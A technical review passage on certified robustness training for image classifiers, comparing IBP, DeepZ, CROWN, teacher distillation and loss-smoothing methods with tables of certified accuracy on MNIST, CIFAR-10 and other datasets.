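The newest methods add a teacher, a second network that has had only adversarial training. Such networks are accurate but almost impossible to certify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) used a CIFAR-10 teacher for 2/255 with an accuracy of 88.23%, but branch and bound certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The paper's method, CC-Dist, adds a term to CC-IBP that keeps the new network's last hidden layer close to the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which trains the new network to give attacked images the class probabilities that the teacher gives the unchanged ones, and adds an IBP loss to make the network certifiable.

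The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each method has a separate network for each radius.

| Method | Source | 2/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| SABR, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 81.96% / 64.11% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
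| CC-Dist, mean of six runs | De Palma | 81.59% / 64.43% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| SortNet | Melis and colleagues | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% |

At 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 50% for Gowal and colleagues' 2018 IBP network to 65% for the best ReLU network in the table. At 8/255 it rose only from 32% to just under 36%, and well-tuned IBP is within half a percentage point of the best ReLU result.

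SortNet, an older non-ReLU design that Melis and colleagues include for comparison, does much better at 8/255. By design, none of its scores can change by more than the largest change to a pixel, so a margin above $2\delta$ at the original image is enough to prove robustness. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this radius, though the impossibility theorem for three points on a line does not show this.

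### Doubts about the comparisons

Kaulen and colleagues argue that much of the apparent progress comes from how researchers tune and report these methods. Each method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, but papers usually publish one setting, and different papers choose different compromises. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched automatically over many settings for each method, with 300 training runs per benchmark. They compared the methods by their Pareto fronts, which keep only the networks that no other network matches or beats on both kinds of accuracy.

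Better settings alone made a large difference. On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes and a radius of 1/255, the better of the two published SABR results listed had an ordinary accuracy of 30.58% and a certified accuracy of 20.96%. The search found a SABR network with 40.61% and 28.86%. De Palma's SABR networks had already averaged 41.13% and 26.46%, so much of this gain was not new. No method was best everywhere. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, SABR tended to give higher ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP slightly higher certified accuracy. At 8/255, even plain IBP contributed to the combined front.

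The comparison between the two teacher methods also depends on the set-up. Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist with their own teacher and the settings they used for AD-CERT, and its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, compared with the 64.43% that De Palma reports. They acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

Another problem is that researchers often tune settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues call this clearly problematic, but did the same in their main experiments to keep the results comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search using images held out from the training set, every front at 2/255 was worse than the one tuned on the test images, so the retuned results in the table are somewhat optimistic.

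Results also vary between repeated training runs, with a standard deviation of up to about half a percentage point. Kaulen and colleagues therefore disregard differences of 0.5 points or less from earlier results. By that standard, plain IBP (35.35% certified accuracy) and AD-CERT (35.84%) are indistinguishable at 8/255.

Kaulen and colleagues recommend that future work focus on larger radii and on networks that take little compute to verify. In their own comparison on CIFAR-10, cutting the verification time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the fronts unchanged, and for MTL-IBP at 2/255 it reduced the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

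## Training with zonotope bounds: why tighter bounds gave weaker guarantees

At large radii, training on DeepZ bounds gave weaker guarantees than IBP, even though DeepZ exaggerates the worst case less. On an ordinary MNIST network, DeepZ proved about four times the radius that the box did. Several groups had already noticed the weaker guarantees when Jovanović and colleagues named the effect the paradox of certified training and tried to explain it.

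### Five bounds, each used for training and proof

Jovanović and colleagues followed the IBP procedure but computed the worst-case scores with five different bounds. They then certified each network with the bound used to train it. The radius was 0.3 for MNIST and for FashionMNIST, which has small pictures of clothing in place of digits, and 8/255 for the two sets of colour photographs. These are the certified accuracies in per cent:

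| Bound | MNIST, dense | MNIST, conv. | Fashion, dense | Fashion, conv. | SVHN, conv. | CIFAR-10, conv. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box | 74.0 | 86.8 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| Slope 0 (hBox) | 57.0 | 83.7 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| Box ranges inside, CROWN for the margin | 70.5 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 64.2 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 57.3 | 70.2 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

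DeepZ does worse than the box in every column, by 17 percentage points on the convolutional MNIST network. hBox also does worse than the box in every column, although its ranges are never wider than the box's.

The comparison is fairest on MNIST, where every method was trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) with carefully tuned settings. On CIFAR-10, box training ran for 3,200 epochs, while DeepZ and hBox training ran for 240 and used random projections to save computation. Only the box runs were repeated with different random seeds. Their standard deviation was about 0.6 points on the convolutional MNIST network and 2.5 on the dense one. The 74.0% in the table for the dense network is the best of ten runs, which averaged 70.7%.

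The result also depends heavily on the radius:

| MNIST network and radius | Box | DeepZ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, 0.1 | 89.5% | 92.5% |
| Dense, 0.2 | 82.4% | 85.1% |
| Dense, 0.3 | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Convolutional, 0.1 | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| Convolutional, 0.2 | 91.3% | 88.8% |
| Convolutional, 0.3 | 86.8% | 69.8% |

Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the paradox rarely appears at small radii. (On FashionMNIST, though, the box beat DeepZ on the convolutional network even at 0.1.)

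### What a perfect optimiser would find

If one bound is at least as tight as another on every network, then with any given weights it proves at least as many images robust. This includes the weights with which the looser bound proves the most. So if training always found the best weights for each bound, the tighter bound would prove at least as many images robust as the looser one.

This applies to hBox and the box. In the experiments, training with hBox failed to find weights that were better by hBox's own measure. On the convolutional MNIST network trained with the box, hBox also proves 86.8% of the test images robust, compared with 83.7% on the network trained with hBox. For the dense network, the figures are 74.0% and 57.0%.

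The argument does not cover DeepZ, which is not always tighter than the box. On the box-trained convolutional network, DeepZ proved only 12.4% of the images robust, and on the DeepZ-trained network, the box proved 0.4%. (The table with these figures appears to have its DeepZ and CROWN headings swapped, so the numbers here follow the order that agrees with the main results.) DeepZ probably does poorly on the box-trained network because box training leaves few dependencies for a zonotope to use, while DeepZ's parallelograms still add negative values at unstable neurons. DeepZ is tighter than the box on ordinary networks, but not necessarily on networks that box training has changed.

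### Jumps in the bound

Training uses gradient descent, which follows the local slope of the loss. This works poorly if the loss jumps, because the slope on one side of a jump gives no information about the loss on the other side.

The earlier example with two identical neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)$, for $x$ in [−1, 1], has such a jump. The output is their difference, which is always 0, and training should raise its lower bound. For $w$ between −1 and 1 both neurons are unstable, and the bounds are

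$$\text{box and hBox: } -(1+w), \qquad \text{DeepZ: } -\frac{1-w^2}{2}.$$

From $w = 1$ upwards both neurons are always on, and hBox is exact.

| $w$ | Box | hBox | DeepZ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.375 |
| 0.99 | −1.99 | −1.99 | −0.01 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Raising $w$ from 0.9 to 1 would make hBox exact. But its bound falls as $w$ rises, so gradient descent lowers $w$. This can continue until $w = -1$, where the bound is also 0 but both neurons are off for every allowed input and contribute nothing to the network.

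CROWN's bound jumps when its lower line under an unstable ReLU switches between slope 0 and slope 1. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w) + 1$ on the same inputs, the lower bound is 1 at $w = 0$ and almost 0 when $w$ is slightly positive.

The box and DeepZ relaxations have no jumps as a neuron's lower and upper input bounds, $l$ and $u$, change. As $l$ approaches 0 from below, DeepZ's slope $u/(u-l)$ approaches 1 and its parallelogram shrinks to the line $y = x$, which is the rule for a neuron that is always on. As $u$ approaches 0 from above, the slope approaches 0, which matches a neuron that is off.

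### Sensitivity to the weights

Since DeepZ's loss is continuous, Jovanović and colleagues attribute its poor results to what they call sensitivity. They shift the first layer's weights by a distance $s$ in a fixed direction and examine how complicated the output bounds become as functions of $s$.

For the box, the bounds are piecewise linear in $s$, because the later layers only multiply by constants, add and apply ReLUs. For DeepZ, every unstable neuron introduces the slope $u/(u-l)$, in which both the numerator and the denominator depend on $s$. Multiplying the neuron's formula by this slope raises its degree. The next affine layer adds many such fractions, and putting them over a common denominator multiplies the degree by the number of neurons. With $M$ neurons per layer, the output bound is a ratio of polynomials of degree up to

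$$2 \cdot 3^B M^{B+1},$$

where $B$ is the number of hidden layers after the first. Two hidden layers of 100 neurons already allow a degree of 60,000. The box and hBox have degree 1 at any depth. A function of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

However, the formula gives only an upper limit, and a ratio of polynomials of very high degree can still be a smooth, simple curve. Jovanović and colleagues show an example where gradient descent gets stuck in a poor local optimum with DeepZ but reaches a better value with the box. The example uses a network with one input, two hidden layers of ten neurons, and random weights, which they picked from several as the clearest illustration.

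### How well the evidence supports the explanation

Jovanović and colleagues ran something close to a controlled experiment on jumps by deliberately loosening the box in two ways. One version widened every range by a fixed amount at both ends before each ReLU. The other widened it by a varying amount that jumped repeatedly as the range moved but never exceeded the fixed amount, so its bounds were always at least as tight. With a maximum widening of 1, the convolutional MNIST network reached a certified accuracy of 80.0% without jumps, 81.8% with a few jumps, and 57.0% with a thousand times as many. Many jumps therefore did far more harm than the extra width, though a few did less.

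There is no matching experiment for sensitivity. During training, Jovanović and colleagues found DeepZ's sensitivity high from early on, but they calculated it by counting the layers with unstable neurons and applying the degree formula. They did not measure the shape of the loss. The explanation for DeepZ therefore rests on a correlation and on the lack of jumps. The two properties also do not rank the methods. Box ranges combined with CROWN for the margin have both jumps and high sensitivity, yet this method beat DeepZ in all six columns. (Its maximum degree is lower than DeepZ's, which could account for some of that.)

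One unlucky setting is unlikely to have caused the gap. The box stayed ahead of DeepZ on both MNIST networks with four other ways of choosing the initial weights, different learning rates, another optimiser, another penalty on large weights, or only part of the training data. Its lead shrank to 0.2 points in one case on the dense network. On the convolutional network, hBox did slightly better than the box in two of these settings.

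Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter bounds. Holding CROWN's lower slope at 1, for example, removed the switch but introduced a new jump where a neuron turns off. Removing that jump as well made the bounds much looser. None of their modifications outperformed the box. The explanation has nevertheless become standard, and De Palma repeats it in 2026.

### Smoothing the loss

If the obstacle is the shape of the loss, changing that shape should let tighter bounds give stronger guarantees. Baader and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. For functions of one input, tighter methods are exact on more networks, so there might be more good networks for training to find. However, their result on the maximum of two inputs limits the possible gain.

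Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at the current weights $\theta$ by its average over randomly perturbed weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta + \sigma z)\big],$$

where the entries of $z$ are independent standard normal variables. They prove that, unless the original loss grows extremely fast, the averaged one has no jumps and can be differentiated any number of times. Averaging also makes local minima shallower. No one can compute the average exactly for a real network, so they estimate its gradient in two ways.

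Policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE) needs only values of the loss, not its gradient. It perturbs the weights by random amounts $e$ in both directions and compares the resulting losses. In the example with two identical neurons, if $w = 0.9$ and $e = 0.3$, hBox gives a lower bound of 0 at $w = 1.2$ and −1.6 at $w = 0.6$, so PGPE correctly raises $w$. It can also train with bounds that have no usable gradient.

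Randomized gradient smoothing (RGS) averages the gradients at perturbed weights. It needs far fewer samples but can miss a jump. At the same two points, hBox's slopes are 0 and −1, and their average, −0.5, still points away from the better value. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS need not recover the gradient of the smoothed loss when the original loss has jumps. Any gains from RGS are therefore weaker evidence that jumps were the problem.

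The size of the perturbation matters too. With $\sigma = 0.01$ in the example, the jump is ten standard deviations away, so smoothing has almost no effect. If $\sigma$ is too large, the loss becomes too flat to guide training. On one small network, Balauca and colleagues found the loss nearly flat at $\sigma = 0.0005$ along the direction they plotted, yet PGPE trained best with values between 0.001 and 0.01, so such plots are evidently a poor way to predict how training will go.

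### Results with PGPE on very small networks

Balauca and colleagues first used PGPE on convolutional networks with only 5,000 to 7,000 parameters. They certified every network with the verifier MN-BaB, so the result did not depend on how tight the training bound was. The columns give certified accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset and radius | Box, usual gradient | CROWN, usual gradient | Box, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
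| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

The box gives better results than CROWN in every row with the usual gradient, but worse results in every row with PGPE, partly because PGPE makes the box's results worse. At the two large radii, the box with the usual gradient gives the best results of the four combinations.

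hBox gained as well. On MNIST its certified accuracy rose from 88.18% to 90.57% at radius 0.1 and from 57.86% to 70.52% at 0.3. This supports the account of its jumps. Balauca and colleagues did not train with DeepZ, so their experiments leave open whether smoothing would rescue it.

Unlike the usual training, PGPE also started from adversarially trained networks. In a separate MNIST test, the starting network already had a certified accuracy of 94.02%. PGPE with CROWN raised this to 94.19% with the standard 256 samples, and to 94.50% with 1,024 samples and 1,192 hours of GPU time. The main comparison doesn't include figures for the starting networks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in that comparison came from PGPE.

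On an even smaller network, with 1,100 parameters, PGPE with CROWN reached 85.00%, compared with 82.46% for the box with the usual gradient. Adding one step of slope optimisation to CROWN raised the 85.00% to 85.15%.

### Results with RGS, and the cost

RGS made it feasible to train larger networks. The next table covers a five-layer network with 166,000 to 1.2 million parameters, depending on the dataset. The third column gives the best result among methods such as SABR and MTL-IBP, which combine boxes with attacks.

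| Dataset and radius | Box | Box with attacks | CROWN with RGS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.82% | 96.28% | 97.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.36% | 53.81% | 54.91% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 13.92% | 18.07% | 19.73% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 87.71% | 88.68% | 87.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.12% | 29.62% | 25.25% |

At the three small radii, CROWN with RGS beats the earlier methods on the same network. On a wider CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, its lead over MTL-IBP grows to three points, 59.34% against 56.36%. Smoothing accounts for only part of the advantage over the box. Without it, CROWN already reached 53.16% on the five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, nearly eight points above the box. So with a strong verifier at a small radius, tighter bounds gave stronger guarantees even without smoothing.

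At the two large radii, CROWN with RGS does worse than even the plain box. Starting from box-trained weights raises its results to 88.69% on MNIST at 0.3, level with MTL-IBP, and 29.25% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, slightly behind MTL-IBP. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii make many more neurons unstable, and that a network therefore needs the strong restrictions of box training to be certifiable at all. They add that the paradox may also have causes that smoothing does not address.

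These methods take a lot of computation. PGPE with CROWN took 3.6 GPU-hours per epoch on the small MNIST network, or about 540 for the full 150 epochs. RGS is up to 40 times faster, but the five-layer network still needed about 70 GPU-hours on MNIST and 350 on CIFAR-10, where box training took ten minutes and one hour on one GPU of the cheaper type used. Most of that computation comes from CROWN, since RGS only doubles the time needed to train with it. The seven-layer network on which researchers usually compare certified training methods would have taken too much computation to train this way. There, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 is well above anything Balauca and colleagues obtained with CROWN.

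### Changing what the zonotope is used for

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, kept the zonotope and changed the loss. Instead of the worst-case scores, their loss uses the centre $c$ and the coefficients $g_{ij}$ of the zonotope that reaches the output:

$$(1-\tau)\,\ell(c) + \frac{\tau}{\delta}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}^2}.$$

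Here $\ell$ is the ordinary cross-entropy, $n$ is the number of classes and $\tau$ sets the balance between accuracy and a small output set. Every coefficient contributes to the second term, so training shrinks the zonotope in all directions, including those that do not reduce the margin.

They certified all networks with a single zonotope pass, and report the average of the best three of five runs:

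| Dataset and radius | IBP | Zonotope loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.58% | 95.89% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 36.83% | 37.79% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 46.93% | 39.60% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 2.89% | 0.02% |

The zonotope-trained networks classified more unchanged images correctly than the box-trained ones on all four datasets, by 17 points on CIFAR-10. Their guarantees were slightly better on two datasets and worse on the other two. Certifying with zonotopes probably favours the zonotope-trained networks, since DeepZ, which uses zonotopes, could prove little about Jovanović and colleagues' box-trained networks at radius 0.3.

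A separate MNIST test used this loss and changed only the shape. The box gave 95.35%, and Koller and colleagues' version of the zonotope gave 96.13%. Zonotopes with Singh and colleagues' rule averaged 94.44%, but their standard deviation of 2.57 points was too large to rank them against the box.

Another approach uses the tighter bound for only part of the training. CROWN-IBP starts with box ranges inside the network and CROWN for the margin, then moves gradually to the plain box. In Jovanović and colleagues' experiments at the large radii, CROWN-IBP beat the box on the dense MNIST network (77.9% against 74.0%) and on CIFAR-10 (30.3% against 29.0%), and matched it on the convolutional MNIST network. Kaulen and colleagues used an automatic search to choose how much weight the CROWN bound keeps at the end of training on CIFAR-10. Higher weights gave better certified accuracy at 2/255, but the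 weight had to be close to zero at 8/255.
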